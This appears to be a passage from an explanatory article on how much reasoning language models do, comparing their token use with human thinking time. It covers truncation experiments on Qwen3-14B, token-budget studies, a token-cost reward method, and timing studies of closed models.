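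Carlon and colleagues ran a similar test with other questions, stopping the model's reasoning part-way and making it answer. Qwen3-14B got 50.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions right without reasoning, 60.0% after at most 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. When allowed to finish, it got 76.8%. Longer reasoning helped, but with rapidly falling returns. Accuracy fell by about 18 points when they swapped in a reasoning trace of the same length from another question, so the content of the trace mattered as well as its length.

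The model was poor at planning for a token limit. Carlon and colleagues asked it to be concise and told it how many tokens it had. The request shortened its traces by 12 to 17%, but stating the limit made hardly any difference. Its median trace on the GPQA questions was about 3,740 tokens with a limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384. People in the bus game, by contrast, thought for less time when they lost points for taking longer. A plain instruction to be brief and reach a usable answer early did help the model, raising its accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points on the MMLU-Pro questions.

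Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) found in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that models adapt to some kinds of difficulty. The researchers gave models from DeepSeek and Alibaba records of trials and asked which two of several variables decided the outcome. A solver can test each pair against all the records, or go through the records one at a time and eliminate pairs that don't fit. The models mostly tested each pair when there were 3 variables, which make only 3 pairs, but relied more on elimination with 16 variables, which make 120. They used elimination less when the rule was that exactly one of the two variables must be on, or that both must match, where a single record eliminates fewer pairs.

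Zhimin Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that models become resource-rational without any training that penalizes computation. Their data show only that the models chose strategies that suited the problem and wrote more for bigger problems, which any method would require. The study had no human participants and did not calculate how much computation each strategy should take a model, so it can't show that the models chose the best one.

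In other cases, a model's effort does not match the difficulty of the problem. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and square the result. Lee et al. (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, offer a partial explanation. They found that the token count at which a model was most likely to answer correctly rose with the number of steps it had to track, but not with the number of possible situations. For example, a model would need more tokens to follow a light through twenty presses of a switch than through five, but replacing the switch with a dial that has many settings would not by itself increase the tokens needed.

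Training can make models more economical. Oh and Gobet describe a method that gives a model a reward for each trace of

log p(right answer with the trace) − log p(right answer without it) − γ × number of tokens,

where γ is the price of a token. Suppose γ is 0.001 and a trace raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 90%. The gain is 0.59, so the trace is worth writing if it takes fewer than about 590 tokens. If the model already has a 95% chance and the trace raises it to 99%, the limit is about 41 tokens. Models trained in this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones. How much a model thinks is therefore partly a choice by its developers, who set the price of its tokens, while nobody can set the price of a person's time so directly.

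### The models nobody has compared

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models released in 2025. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that the strongest models may not fail in the same ways. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the Apple study that included the Tower of Hanoi, attributing its results to a training quirk that had disappeared by GPT-5.5.

Some studies have timed closed models, but they don't repeat Wang's comparison. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 answered multiple-choice questions on oral surgery in a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. Two versions of Google's Gemini were also faster when right. The test had no human participants, and it pooled easy and hard questions, so the difference could come entirely from question difficulty. *How AI agents search* found that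 agents looking for information usually left shorter traces when their answers were correct, though the effects were small and absent in some agents.

The effort setting has a larger effect in at least one closed model than it did in Hu and Wang's tests. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* examines how easily features such as a preselected default option sway an agent's choices. More reasoning made the strongest models harder to sway, but it also raised costs. When the agent faced a default option, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much on low effort as on minimal, and more than 100 times as much on medium.

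Repeating Wang's study with the strongest models of late 2026 would require new puzzles. The best models solve more than 90% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC, which leaves too few failures to compare with the successes. Researchers would need puzzles that people and the newest models each solve only some of the time, and would have to give each model many tries at each one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also don't publish their models' raw traces, so outsiders can estimate how long a trace is but can't count the hesitations in it.
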